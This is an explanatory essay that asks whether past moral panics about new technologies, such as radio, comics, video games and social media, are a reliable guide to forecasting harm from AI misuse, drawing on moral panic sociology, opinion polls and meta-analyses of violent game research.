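# Past technology moral panics as a guide to forecasting harm from AI misuse

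## What is the argument from past technology panics?

The argument from past technology panics is a common reply to warnings about artificial intelligence (AI). People who make it point out that critics once expected novels, jazz records, the cinema and even the bicycle to corrupt the young or drive their users mad. They say that none of this happened, and that today's warnings about AI will probably look just as silly in fifty years. The argument relies on the track record of past warnings, and it appeals to people partly because it requires no knowledge of how AI works.

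People use the argument from past technology panics to answer two different warnings. The first is about AI misuse, which is the deliberate use of an AI system by a person or group to harm others, for instance by cloning a voice to defraud a pensioner. Misuse excludes accidents and cases where a system acts against its users' wishes. The second warning is that AI could wipe out humanity, usually through systems that humans no longer control. Some of the best-known critics of AI panic find one of these warnings absurd and the other obvious.

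### What makes an alarm a panic

The sociologist Stanley Cohen set out the idea of a *moral panic* in his 1972 book *Folk Devils and Moral Panics*, a study of how Britain reacted to seaside scuffles between two youth groups, the Mods and the Rockers. Critcher (2008), in *Moral Panic Analysis*, quotes the sequence Cohen described. Something emerges as "a threat to societal values and interests", the mass media stereotype it, editors, bishops and politicians take a moral stand against it, and experts give their opinions. People then find some way of coping, and the condition either fades from view or "deteriorates and becomes more visible", so in Cohen's account a panic can end with the trouble getting worse.

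In 1994 two other sociologists, Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda, turned the idea into a checklist of five criteria:

- concern, which shows up in polls, press coverage and lobbying
- hostility towards the people held responsible
- at least some consensus that the threat is real
- disproportionality, meaning more concern than the objective harm warrants
- volatility: the alarm flares up and dies down quickly

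A moral panic is a wave of public alarm, out of proportion to the harm, about a supposed threat to society. A technology panic is a moral panic about a new technology or its users. Disproportion is the most important part of the definition, because without it the public is only worried, and may have good reason to be.

Goode (2008), in *Moral panics and disproportionality*, argues that disproportion can be measured, and uses LSD in the 1960s as his test case. In 1966 the chair of a New Jersey drug commission called LSD the greatest threat facing the country, more dangerous than the Vietnam War. Alcohol, which can also cause hallucinations and does irreparable harm to fetuses, provoked no comparable outcry. In 1967 *Science* printed a report that LSD damaged chromosomes, and the news spread nationwide; a careful refutation in 1971 received far less attention. Goode also cautions that disproportion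 does not mean the activity is harmless, a point that people who use the term casually tend to omit.

Proportion is harder to measure when the harm lies in the future. Garland (2008), in *On the concept of moral panic*, observes that the label comes from outsiders and almost never from the people who are alarmed. He adds that disputes over proportion tend to be intractable because they concern the size of a potential threat as well as conduct that can be counted. He also describes how Philip Jenkins, who wrote several books on moral panics, set out to debunk the fear that child abuse images were a major problem on the web. Jenkins changed his mind after investigating, and in 2001 he published a book trying to raise public concern.

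A critic who starts by calling the present alarm about AI a moral panic has assumed the conclusion, because the label already includes a finding about how much harm there is. For LSD, that finding came from evidence people could check, but the two sides of the AI debate still disagree about how much harm misuse will cause.

### Forecasting from similar cases

The argument is stronger as a forecast. Suppose the smoke detector in an office kitchen has gone off twenty times, nineteen because of toast and once because of a fire. When it goes off again, a sensible first guess is a one-in-twenty chance of fire. The twenty earlier alarms are a *reference class*, a set of past cases similar enough to the new one that their outcomes can help forecast it. One in twenty is the *base rate*, the share of those cases in which the outcome occurred.

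The *outside view* means forecasting from the base rate before looking at the details of the case. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo, in a 1993 paper on how managers misjudge risk, contrasted it with the inside view, in which forecasters reason from the particulars of their own project and are usually too optimistic. The particulars still matter. If the corridor smells of smoke, one in twenty is much too low an estimate of the chance of fire. It can also be reasonable to leave the building when a fire is unlikely.

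The office workers have some advantages that historians of technology lack. Every alarm came from the same detector, and people logged and investigated each one.

### The argument in four steps

1. *New technologies regularly provoke alarm.* For this to help the argument, harmless technologies must provoke alarm about as readily as harmful ones, so that people learn little from hearing it.
2. *The alarms have mostly been false.* A false alarm is a warning whose predicted harm did not occur and would not have occurred without the response to the warning, so someone must have checked each prediction against later measurements and ruled out that precautions did the work.
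3. *Alarm about AI misuse is of the same kind.* The likeness has to lie in whatever made the earlier alarms false, and a similar tone in the headlines is not enough.
4. *So alarm about AI misuse is probably false too.* This follows only if no direct evidence about AI misuse outweighs the base rate.

Historians can estimate how often past alarms about technology were false, though the answer depends heavily on who compiled the list of alarms. Forecasters must also judge whether AI misuse resembles those cases, and one who compares AI with burglars' tools will make a different forecast from one who compares it with dime novels.

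The conclusion is also weaker than it sounds, because a prediction can overstate a harm that still occurs. If the police predict ten thousand cases of some new fraud and only two thousand follow, two thousand people have still lost their money.

### Who makes the argument

The Center for Data Innovation, a technology-policy think tank, published a long and careful version of the argument in May 2023. *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*, by Grady and Castro, traces printed books, recorded sound and motion pictures through a cycle in which fear rises, peaks and fades as the public gets used to the new tool. Its examples are good. In 1884 the *Boston Globe* reported that two 14-year-old boys had read dime novels and then run away from home. Headlines in the 1920s blamed jazz for suicide and murder. Herbert Samuel, Britain's Home Secretary, said in 1916 that films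 were to a considerable extent behind a rise in juvenile delinquency; in 1932, in the same office, he told Parliament that the cinema on the whole prevented more crime than it caused. When the technology critic Tristan Harris claimed that no one had been upset by the bicycle, Grady and Castro could point to claims in old newspapers that bicycles drove people insane.

They advised lawmakers to put off any rules aimed at generative AI (systems that produce text, images or music on request) until the panic had passed. They also rejected the objection that AI is a special case, with a heading that reads "This Time Is Not Different".

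The argument is weakest in its comparison of generative AI to earlier media. Grady and Castro say that generative AI shares three traits with books, records and films: it has many functions, it offers new types of content, and it makes content cheaper to produce. These similarities are relevant to whether machine-written stories will corrupt their readers, but much less relevant to whether a fraudster can use machine-written letters to empty bank accounts. Grady and Castro count new cybersecurity threats, including deepfakes (convincing fabricated images or recordings of people), among the actual risks, but call the fear of AI misinformation overblown. They also grant that some past harms failed to appear because society and markets adapted. This weakens their argument somewhat, because a warning that led people to fix the problem was not a false alarm.

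The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen was blunter. *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world,’* (Guzman, 2023) reported on his manifesto of nearly 7,000 words the day it came out, 6 June 2023. On the website of his firm, a16z, Andreessen wrote that every new technology that matters "has sparked a moral panic", from electric lighting to the internet. For evidence he sent readers to the Pessimists Archive, an online collection of old alarms about new things, saying "their history makes the pattern vividly clear". The people behind the archive hold that looking back at old fears is the best antidote to new ones, and their supporters say they back it to defend technological progress. A collection with that purpose can prove that false alarms happen, but it is a poor guide to how often they do.

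Andreessen then does something that people who cite him against misuse warnings tend to leave out. He lists five feared risks of AI and rejects four of them: that it will kill everyone, ruin society, destroy jobs or deepen inequality. The fifth he accepts, in these words: "AI will make it easier for bad people to do bad things." He adds that a moral panic does not show that there is nothing to worry about. His quarrel with those who fear misuse is mostly about the remedy, since he wants governments to enforce existing criminal law and use AI for defence, and opposes bans. (He does put hate speech and misinformation under the ruin of society, so some of what others would call misuse is among the fears he rejects.)

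James A. Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, makes the boldest historical claim. In *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, he places AI at the end of a series of panics "all of which have proven to be wrong". Most of his examples (mass famine, overpopulation, peak oil) are not about technology. He makes an exception for nuclear weapons, which he considers the only technology ever built that could cause an existential catastrophe. He mainly disputes the fear of extinction and does not discuss misuse. Similarly, the AI researcher Andrew Ng wondered, in an endorsement that Pessimists Archive reprints, whether statements about AI and human extinction would one day feature on the site.

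### The alarm of autumn 2026

By September 2026, most Americans shared the fear that these writers mocked. Public First polled 2,064 American adults online for *Politico* between 13 and 15 September. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% said it was "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. In total, 63% saw at least a moderate risk, including 70% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters and 60% of Donald Trump's. On AI development, 48% wanted a pause and 31% wanted it to continue.

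Those answers concern extinction, but a survey published on 30 September also asked about misuse. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. When asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. "Harm to humanity" suggests harm on a large scale, though, so someone who fears phone calls from cloned voices may not have thought the question covered that fear.

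The two polls establish concern and a fair amount of consensus, which are both on Goode and Ben-Yehuda's checklist. They cannot establish disproportion, another item on the list, because that requires comparing how worried respondents are with how much harm there is, and the polls measure only the worry.

The columnist Hammer (2026) nonetheless cited the *Politico* figure in *AI Moral Panic Demands Leadership, Not Pandering* and called the mood a "baseless moral panic", likening it to the Salem witch trials and to the lockdowns and mask mandates of Covid-19. A week later, another columnist, Lind (2026), argued in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic* that existing laws, suitably modified, can deal with any threats from AI. Witch trials and lockdowns are not technologies, so the history of electric light and the bicycle doesn't support these comparisons, whatever that history shows. Hammer,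 too, counts some misuse as a valid concern, such as AI helping a man rob the local bank.

The critics who talk most about panic mostly dispute warnings about extinction and concede at least some of the danger from misuse. But Grady and Castro use the argument against warnings about one kind of misuse, misinformation, and anyone could extend it to fraud, hacking or weapons. Whether that extension is sound depends on how earlier predictions turned out, especially predictions that people would use a new tool to hurt someone.

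### Five verdicts on a prediction

Scoring old predictions only as right or wrong discards too much information. Lewis's list of failed prophecies includes a pundit's 2019 forecast that the next pandemic would quickly cause tens of millions of deaths. He objects that Covid-19 killed 7 million over three years. The number was wrong by his count, but the forecast warned of a deadly pandemic just before one arrived, so it is odd to count it as a false alarm.

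Five verdicts cover the predictions people made about video games, the early internet, encryption, virtual reality and tools that can also be used as weapons.

| Verdict | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Came true | The predicted harm occurred, on roughly the predicted scale and in the predicted time |
| Came true late | The predicted harm occurred, but after the time the predictor gave or plainly implied |
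| Came true in another form | A related harm occurred, but it hit different people, arrived by a different route or was of a clearly different size |
| Did not come true | The time has passed, someone has measured, and the harm is absent or negligible |
| Cannot be judged | The prediction was too vague, nobody measured, the time has not yet passed, or precautions may have prevented the harm |

Lewis's pandemic warning came true in another form, but a warning in an 1878 *New York Times* piece cannot be judged. The piece, which Grady and Castro quote for its absurdity, warned that people with a recording machine in the house would no longer dare to speak their minds in front of their own families. This may well have been wrong, but no one measured how freely Victorian families talked before and after the phonograph.

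Each prediction therefore needs a date and a measure before anyone can judge whether it came true. Much of the disagreement will be over harms that came late or in another form. If a sceptic counts all of those as misses and a campaigner counts them as hits, they can get very different base rates from the same list.

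## Why do technology panics recur, and is alarm evidence of harm?

Researchers have seldom measured the harm from a new technology while people still cared about the answer. The psychologist Orben (2020) proposes an explanation in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*. In her account, the public becomes alarmed about a new technology and politicians pass the problem to scientists. The scientists start from scratch, and a newer technology arrives before they have an answer.

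### Orben's cycle, from radio to comics

Americans owned 6,000 radios in 1922 and 44 million in 1940. In 1941 the paediatrician Mary Preston published a study of hundreds of children aged 6 to 16, and concluded that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and at the cinema. Many, she wrote, consumed them "much as a chronic alcoholic does drink". The children who took in the most were more nervous, and they ate and slept worse. (They may have been nervous before they ever switched on the radio, which a simple comparison of this kind can't rule out.)

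Orben traces such fears partly to technological determinism, the belief that technology drives social change and that society can do little to steer it. In one study she cites, 53% of policymakers agreed that technology is an autonomous force that nobody can stop. People who think this way readily blame the newest device for other problems, and they worry most about children, whose free time it fills. Some of them recognized that earlier technologies had caused similar fears. In 1935 Sidonie Gruenberg, who directed the Child Study Association of America, warned of radio that "no locks will keep this intruder out", but also remarked that the cinema, the car, the telephone and the cheap paperback had each frightened parents in much the same way.

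Politicians took up a fear like this about comic books. In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham argued that comics contributed to many children's maladjustment. Juvenile delinquency had been rising, and comics were easier to tackle than its deeper social causes. Senator Estes Kefauver raised his national profile by investigating comics. Wertham's work helped bring about laws restricting them, but adolescent aggression remained a serious problem afterwards. This is evidence that comics weren't a main cause, though they could have been a minor one.

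Scientists played only a minor part in the arguments over radio and comics. Since then, Orben argues, politicians have learned to commission research, which lets them look tough on an industry while leaving the solution to others. The researchers get money and attention but have little theory to build on. They usually start by asking whether the technology as a whole harms children in general, and only later ask which children and which uses. By 1941, researchers studying film and radio were already examining differences in age and past experience, but their successors started over with television, then video games, then social media. In 1951 one researcher was already complaining that "we seem to go through the same stages" each time.

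Good evidence was sometimes available, but it did not end the alarm. A large British study found that television did not make children more aggressive, yet an American task force later named television violence as a major contributor to the country's violence. In 1989 an editorial in *Pediatrics* urged professionals not to play down television's effects just because the literature lacked straightforward statistical proof. According to Orben, a panic usually ends when the next technology comes along. Few people now ask politicians to act on radio because they worry about phones instead.

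If worry about radio faded because television arrived, the fading is not evidence that Preston was wrong, and anyone counting false alarms would still have to check Preston's claims. Orben does not treat the cycle as proof that new technologies are safe. She thinks it is "just a matter of time" before someone invents a harmful one, and she wants faster research so that society can spot it early.

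### Rival accounts of the pattern

Grady and Castro, the think-tank analysts who urged lawmakers to hold off on generative AI, give a different reason for the fading. They call their stages Trusting Beginnings, Rising Panic, Deflating Fears and Moving On. Fear deflates, they say, because people have used the new tool and can see that the alarmists exaggerated. If so, the fading would reflect the public's judgment of the technology. But they write of the final stage that "the tech apocalypse never arrives," and their model has no stage at which a technology does serious damage and the alarm turns out to be right.

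The media scholar Alice Marwick popularized the word "technopanic". Her 2008 paper *To Catch a Predator?* compares the 1996 alarm over internet pornography with the later alarm over sexual predators on MySpace, then a leading social network. By her definition, a technopanic concerns a new medium, involves treating young people's use of it as a sickness, and leads to attempts to control either the young people or the companies that serve them. In the MySpace case, members of Congress debated a bill that would have made schools and libraries block almost any site where users could communicate. Marwick thinks that a few sensational cases drove the bill and that it would have missed the underlying problem. She also says that both panics grew out of legitimate concerns, and that the extent of the harm was not her main question.

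Adam Thierer, then at the free-market Mercatus Center, was more interested in who gains from fear. In *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle*, Thierer (2013) borrowed the idea of threat inflation from foreign policy scholars, who use it for attempts by elites to make a threat seem bigger or more urgent than a disinterested analyst would judge it to be. One of his examples is talk of a "digital Pearl Harbor". He argues that activists, journalists, politicians and researchers seeking grants all have reasons to keep a fear alive, and that companies encourage regulators to act against their rivals, as Google and Microsoft did to each other. He worries that repeated false alarms will lead the public to ignore a real one.

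The incentives Thierer describes are real, but they would operate just as well if the threat were genuine. Politicians can win votes and newspapers can sell copies by warning of a danger that exists. His definition also requires comparing the rhetoric with a disinterested analysis, which usually does not exist yet for a new technology.

These accounts are also limited in what they cover. Orben, Marwick, and Grady and Castro mostly describe fears about what a medium does to its users, especially the young. Thierer also includes cyber-attacks, where the feared harm comes from someone else's use, as it does with AI misuse.

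### What calling something a panic leaves open

Alarm about a technology can have all the marks of a panic, including lurid headlines, grandstanding politicians and a widely hated villain, even when the harm is real, because true warnings attract headlines and politicians too.

In the early 1990s, stories of satanic ritual abuse gripped Britain. Garland regards them as entirely delusional, though courts sent people to prison over the alleged abuse. Ordinary child abuse and neglect also set off public outcries, and he calls these practices "all too real". Anyone who used the volume of the outcry to judge whether the abuse was real would have been wrong about one of the two. Sociologists have also studied the reaction to AIDS, which killed very large numbers of people, as a moral panic.

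Critcher surveyed decades of such studies and found that the problem behind a panic can be almost wholly invented, small but exaggerated, or large and distorted. He also lists subjects, including rape, where the ingredients of a panic seemed to be present but no panic followed. So people can be much more or much less alarmed than the harm warrants. Alarm is evidence of harm only to the extent that harmful technologies cause more of it than harmless ones do.

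The style of an alarm may help show whether it is exaggerated. Goode, who used the case of LSD to show that disproportion can be measured, becomes suspicious when atrocity stories turn out to be false, when people present rare bad outcomes as typical, when they use words like "epidemic" and "plague", and when politicians propose suspending constitutional guarantees. The clue about false stories is the most useful, since applying it requires checking the facts. Strong language is a much poorer guide, because people also use it when the danger is real.

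The best-known attack on the concept of moral panic came from the criminologist P. A. J. Waddington, who objected to *Policing the Crisis*, a 1978 book by Stuart Hall and colleagues. They had called Britain's alarm about mugging in the early 1970s a moral panic, partly because official figures did not show crime getting dramatically worse. In *Mugging as a Moral Panic*, first published in 1986, Waddington (1995) replied that Hall and his colleagues had confused the rate of change with the amount of change. If robberies rose from 1,000 to 1,500 and then to 2,100, for example, growth would slow from 50% to 40%. A writer who looked only at those percentages would report that the problem was easing, even though the second rise added 600 robberies and the first added 500.

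Waddington also complained that Hall and his colleagues gave no criterion of proportion, so nobody could distinguish a panic from what they called a "sober, realistic appraisal". For a harm that has already happened, researchers can fill this gap by counting the victims and comparing the reaction with reactions to similar harms. Judging proportion is much harder when worse may still be to come, as it was after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Six months after the attacks, a journalist asked several moral panic scholars, including Goode, whether the response was a panic. They agreed that it fitted the model in most respects but declined to call it one. Garland thinks they were mainly reluctant to express scepticism amid so much grief, but he adds that in early 2002 nobody knew how many more attacks were coming. Within about six years, other writers were freely calling the response a moral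 panic.

### Risks that do not fit the model

In 2001 the sociologist Sheldon Ungar argued that the moral panic model fits some fears much better than others. Cavanagh (2007) sets out his reasoning in *Taxonomies of anxiety*. In a classic panic, powerful people direct outrage at a *folk devil*, a despised group such as the Mods. Alarm about nuclear power or environmental damage tends to come from ordinary citizens and is often aimed at the powerful. Blame passes from one institution to another. Experts contradict each other, and Ungar held that nobody can sensibly call the fear exaggerated when the feared event lies in the future.

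Ungar overstated that last point. Engineers can estimate the chance of a reactor accident before one happens, and someone who puts it a thousand times higher has exaggerated, even if the estimate is rough. But he was right that a forecast of future harm needs different evidence from a count of past crimes.

Cavanagh applied Ungar's distinction between panic and risk to British press coverage of the internet from 1995 to 2000, and found both kinds of fear together. The coverage had a folk devil, the paedophile in the chatroom, but also plenty of blame for institutions. In August 1996 the *Observer* accused two named individuals, one of them a director of an internet provider, of being links in an "international paedophile chain", while the *Telegraph* blamed the governments of Holland and Sweden for tolerating illegal material. Cavanagh concluded that panic and risk are two ways of framing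 the same anxieties. Another sociologist, Sean Hier, had already made a similar argument in reply to Ungar, predicting that a society preoccupied with risk would have more moral panics.

Fear of AI misuse is mixed in the same way. Fraudsters and terrorists are obvious villains, but people also blame the companies that build the systems, and much of the harm they fear has not happened yet.

Defenders of the moral panic concept have better replies to Waddington than to Ungar. Goode points out that some critics contradict themselves by saying that nobody can measure proportion and then insisting that the public's concern was proportionate. Critcher regards the models as a starting point for analysis, which a researcher must then complete with facts about the case. Stanley Cohen, like Goode, accepted that people can overreact to a real problem, and he thought social scientists should keep checking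 claims about such problems.

These replies preserve the concept of moral panic, but at the expense of the inference that sceptics about AI misuse need. If a panic can form around a real problem, sceptics cannot conclude from the existence of a panic that there is no problem.

### Teenagers and social media

The dispute over social media and teenagers is the latest example of the cycle, and it is a useful test because serious researchers disagree. Social psychologist Jonathan Haidt's 2024 book *The Anxious Generation* argues that smartphones and social media caused a steep decline in teenagers' mental health from the early 2010s. His newsletter After Babel has since grouped the evidence under seven headings, including testimony from the adults who spend the most time with young people. After Babel's *The Case Against Social Media* cites a 2025 Pew Research Center survey in which 44% of parents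 named social media as the most negative influence on teenagers' mental health.

Testimony from parents and teachers deserves some weight because they notice things that questionnaires miss. But many parents in the 1930s were sure that radio was harming their children. A mother who sees that her daughter is unhappy and always on her phone can't tell how happy the girl would have been without it. Using parents' alarm as evidence that the alarm is justified also counts the same thing twice.

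Orben and the psychologist Andrew Przybylski reached a much less frightening result in 2019, from surveys of more than 350,000 British and American teenagers. Digital technology use accounted for at most 0.4% of the variation in their well-being. That is a correlation of at most about 0.06, and the causation may run either way. The psychologist Candice Odgers argued in her *Nature* review of Haidt's book that young people who already have mental health problems may use social media more or differently, and that the research does not support the claim that social media caused an epidemic of mental illness.

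A small correlation can still matter when almost everyone uses the technology. If teenagers were split into a heavier-using half and a lighter-using half, a correlation of 0.06 would mean that about 52% of the heavier users had below-average well-being, against 48% of the lighter users. If the link were entirely causal, that gap of four percentage points would be about 200,000 of the five million heavier users in a country with ten million teenagers, though most of them would be only slightly worse off. An average can also hide severe harm to a few teenagers, which is what many parents fear.

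Experiments have not yet settled which way the link runs. Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025) report in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* that observational studies often find worrying associations, while randomised trials tend to find small, conflicting or null effects. Reviewers usually trust the trials more and conclude that people are worrying too much. Bak-Coleman and his colleagues, who include Orben, object because trials have limits too. One limit is scale. An experimenter who pays one girl to leave Instagram for a month learns little about what would happen if her whole class left, because her friends are still on it.

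Australia acted before the debate was settled. Since 10 December 2025, its law has required the major platforms to take reasonable steps to keep children under 16 from holding accounts. Because the ban affects whole classrooms at once, it could reveal effects that small trials miss, provided that enough teenagers stay off the platforms. But if teenagers' mental health improves, someone looking back in 2040 may count Haidt's book as a false alarm, even if the ban caused the improvement.

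We cannot yet judge whether social media caused most of the decline. The evidence that it did is weak, but the studies that found no large effect were not well suited to detecting one that works through whole groups of friends.

### When the evidence comes too late

In 2020 Orben put much of the blame for slow progress on her own discipline. Five years later, she and J. Nathan Matias, a researcher at Cornell University, paid more attention to the companies' role. *Fixing the science of digital technology harms* (Orben and Matias, 2025) begins with Molly Russell, a 14-year-old Londoner who took her own life in 2017. An inquest attributed her death to "depression and the negative effects of online content". The psychiatrist lost sleep for weeks after examining what the platforms had shown Russell. Yet scientists were still debating whether such technologies do harm at all.

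Orben and Matias describe a loop in which technology companies spend too little on safety research and leave the work to independent scientists, who lack money and access to the companies' data. Those scientists cannot produce strong causal evidence in time. Without it, governments struggle to regulate, so the companies have even less reason to pay for research. In the University of Cambridge announcement of the paper, Matias adds that products change every day or week, so a study can be out of date before researchers finish it. He compares technology executives to those in the oil and chemical industries, who used the slow pace of science to deflect responsibility.

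Delay makes a technology harder to control. Orben drew on David Collingridge, who observed in 1980 that by the time a technology's bad effects become apparent, so much of society has adjusted to it that changing course is slow and expensive. Early on, when control would be easy, nobody has the evidence to justify it.

This also weakens the common argument that no one has proved any harm from a new technology after several years. The lack of proof is informative only if people were looking for harm and had the means to find it. When a company declines to share its data, several years without proof are compatible with either a harmless product or a damaging one.

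Orben and Matias propose public registries where people can report harms, similar to the crash databases that inform car safety. They also want governments to test remedies while research continues, based on what they call "minimum viable evidence". Panels of experts or members of the public would set the threshold for evidence, which would be lower for any company that obstructed independent research. Lowering the threshold would mean that officials sometimes acted against products that later proved harmless, as lawmakers probably did with comics, but it would also give companies a reason to open their records.

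## Did violent video games make people more violent?

Fears about radio and comics mostly faded before anyone had tested them properly, but researchers kept studying violent video games. Psychologists have tested players for about four decades, and economists have compared game sales with crime records. Neither group has found good evidence that games caused a rise in violent crime. Psychologists still disagree about whether games make children slightly more aggressive. That is a different claim, but people on both sides often use evidence about aggression to argue about crime.

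### The predictions

On 9 December 1993 the US Senate opened hearings on violence in video games. The senators were upset about *Mortal Kombat*, in which a winning fighter can rip out the loser's spine, and *Night Trap*, in which intruders stalk young women at a sleepover. Senator Joseph Lieberman said that such games taught children to enjoy inflicting torture. Facing the threat of legislation, the industry agreed in 1994 to put age ratings on its games.

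The fear grew after 20 April 1999, when two students killed twelve other students and a teacher at Columbine High School in Colorado. Both killers had played the shooting game *Doom*. David Grossman, a retired army officer who had taught psychology at West Point, called such games "murder simulators". He argued that they train children to kill much as armies train soldiers, by having them fire at human shapes until firing becomes automatic. President Bill Clinton repeated Grossman's claim within days of the shooting.

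In 2005, California banned the sale or rental of violent games to anyone under 18. Its legislators declared that the games made minors more likely to feel aggressive and to behave violently. The Supreme Court struck down the law seven to two in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011). Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for the majority that the state's studies showed at best a correlation with tiny effects, such as children making louder noises for a few minutes after playing. Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, thought the evidence was good enough for the legislature to act on. The case doesn't settle whether violent games make people more violent, because the ruling was about free speech and the Court demanded stronger proof than it would have for an ordinary safety law.

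Lieberman's claim is too vague to test as he worded it, but Grossman's is much easier to test. If games train children to kill, and tens of millions of children play them, the number of young killers should go up.

### Noise blasts and questionnaires

The loud noises Scalia mentioned came from a standard laboratory test. A participant plays a game, then competes against a supposed opponent to react fastest, and chooses how loud a blast of noise the loser will hear. Researchers treat a louder or longer blast as more aggression. They can't let participants attack each other, so they use a *proxy*, a measure that stands in for the outcome people care about. But choosing a loud noise with the experimenter's permission is very different from committing an assault.

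The test also gives researchers a lot of freedom in how they score it. *Violent video game engagement is not associated with adolescents' aggressive behaviour* (Przybylski and Weinstein, 2019) notes that more than 125 papers have used the test and scored it in more than 155 different ways. A researcher who tries several scoring methods and reports the one that shows an effect can easily mistake a chance result for a real one. Surveys have similar problems. One study of children in Singapore measured a game's violence partly by asking how often its characters tried to hurt each other's feelings.

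Participants may also guess what the researchers are looking for. This can hide a link between violent games and aggression as well as create a false one, although critics usually assume that it makes games look worse than they are. For *The Game Within the Game*, Seetahul and Greitemeyer (2024) ran two experiments, with 788 and 1,182 participants. They told some people that the researchers wanted to confirm that violent games increase aggression, and others that the researchers wanted to confirm that games have no effect. Among people who believed the researchers expected no effect, those who played more violent games appeared more aggressive. The link vanished among those who believed the researchers expected harm, because habitual players then appeared less aggressive, perhaps to defend their hobby.

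### How strong is the link with aggression?

The psychologist Craig Anderson and colleagues made the strongest case against games in *Violent video game effects on aggression, empathy, and prosocial behavior* (2010). This meta-analysis pooled the results of many earlier studies, with about 130,000 participants in Japan and Western countries. The studies included experiments, one-off surveys and longitudinal studies, which follow the same people over time. Anderson and his colleagues concluded that the evidence "strongly suggests" that violent games are a cause of aggressive behaviour.

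Joseph Hilgard and colleagues later re-analysed those data and found signs of publication bias, where studies that find an effect are more likely to be published. The bias looked especially strong among the studies Anderson's team had rated best. In the surveys, though, the correlation between playing violent games and aggression stayed at about 0.21, across 37 studies and 29,113 people. A correlation of 0 means no link and 1 means a perfect one. That correlation may be weak evidence of what games do to people, because aggressive children may prefer violent games.

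*Metaanalysis of the Relationship Between Violent Video Game Play and Physical Aggression* (Prescott, Sargent and Hull, 2018) pooled 24 longitudinal studies of more than 17,000 young people. The average age in each study was between 9 and 19, and follow-up lasted from three months to four years. Playing more violent games predicted more physical aggression later, with a standardized regression coefficient of 0.106 after controlling for each person's initial aggression. The coefficient fell to 0.078 after also controlling for every other factor the studies had measured.

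To see how much of the variation in aggression a correlation of 0.08 accounts for, square it:

0.08 × 0.08 = 0.0064, or 0.64%

Prescott's figure is a regression coefficient, so violent play could explain at most 0.64% of the differences in later aggression between young people beyond what the other factors already explain. A teenager whose violent play is one standard deviation above average would be at about the 53rd percentile for later aggression instead of the 50th. The psychologist Christopher Ferguson told Scientific American that an effect this small is essentially meaningless and may come from flaws in the studies.

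Ferguson then helped run a rival meta-analysis, *Do longitudinal studies support long-term relationships between aggressive game play and youth* (Drummond, Sauer and Ferguson, 2020), which pooled 28 samples with about 21,000 young people and found an effect size of 0.059. The three researchers had announced before starting that they would treat anything below 0.10 as too small to support a meaningful link. They admit that this threshold is controversial. One reviewer of their paper wanted it as low as 0.04 and another as high as 0.2.

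Drummond and his colleagues got their more interesting results by comparing the studies. If the harm built up over years of play, studies that followed children for longer should have found bigger effects, but they found slightly smaller ones. Studies that cited no conflicting research found an average effect of 0.114, against 0.032 for the rest. Studies that followed more of what the team considered best practice, such as standardised measures of aggression and independent ratings of the games, found an average effect of 0.012, which is indistinguishable from zero. That last analysis deserves some caution because it was exploratory and the team, who are sceptics, chose the list of best practices.

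The two meta-analyses agree more than their conclusions suggest. Prescott's margin of error runs from 0.053 to 0.102, which overlaps with Drummond's, from 0.034 to 0.084. Maya Mathur and Tyler VanderWeele made a similar point in 2019 in *Finding Common Ground in Meta-Analysis “Wars” on Violent Video Games*. They looked at the whole spread of results in the rival meta-analyses, not just the averages, and found that most effects pointed towards more aggression but almost all were quite small. They have also argued that small effects can add up when so many people play. The sceptics replied, in *Divergent meta-analyses do not present uniform evidence that violent video game content*, that Mathur and VanderWeele had wrongly assumed the meta-analyses were equally sound. This objection is fair, because a flaw that many studies share will push most of their results in the same direction.

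### Analysing the same data twice

Przybylski and Weinstein tried to avoid the problem of flexible methods by publishing their plan before they collected data. In March 2018 they surveyed 1,004 British teenagers aged 14 and 15, along with a parent or carer for each. The teenagers named the games they played most, and an assistant who did not know the purpose of the study looked up whether each game carried an official violence label. The parents and carers reported on the teenagers' behaviour, including fighting and bullying.

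The simple correlation between violent play and aggressive behaviour was 0.078. After Przybylski and Weinstein accounted for gender and for how aggressive the teenagers said they were in general, it dropped to 0.01, with a margin of error from −0.08 to 0.10. They concluded that violent play had no measurable link with aggressive behaviour. Their result rules out the 0.21 from the older surveys but not Prescott's 0.078, which falls inside the margin.

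*The Question of Violent Video Games and Aggression* (2025) re-analyzed the same data with different measures and controls and found the link again. It makes a particularly good criticism of comparing only teenagers with similar tempers. If games make a teenager more aggressive, his description of his own temper will probably reflect that, so the comparison could remove the very effect that Przybylski and Weinstein were looking for. However, the methods for the re-analysis were chosen after the original result was public, and advance plans are meant to limit that kind of freedom.

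A similar argument broke out in 2026 over a study by David Lacko and colleagues, who had followed Czech adolescents for two years from about age 11. According to Hedrih (2024), in *Study finds little evidence linking violent video games to increased aggression*, the more physically aggressive adolescents tended to play slightly more violent games. But Lacko and his colleagues found little sign that the games had made them aggressive. *Best Practice Procedures in Longitudinal Research of Violent Media Effects*, by Zhaojun Teng and Brad Bushman, raised six major concerns about the study, including that it drew conclusions about causes from correlations.

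Part of the disagreement is about how to score a player who likes several games. Lacko's team used the most violent game each adolescent named, while Teng and Bushman preferred an average that accounted for playing time. Lacko, Machackova and Smahel (2026) tried several methods in their reply, *Analytical Robustness and Competing Interpretations in Violent Video Game Research*. They concede that some results changed with the method, but say that none of the methods consistently showed games causing aggression. They also found arithmetic errors in their critics' data. For one participant, whose games scored 2, 4 and 3, the critics had recorded an average of 4 instead of 3.

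An effect is probably small if it appears under one reasonable scoring method and disappears under another. The average effect of violent games on aggression is most likely between zero and 0.1.

### What happened to violent crime

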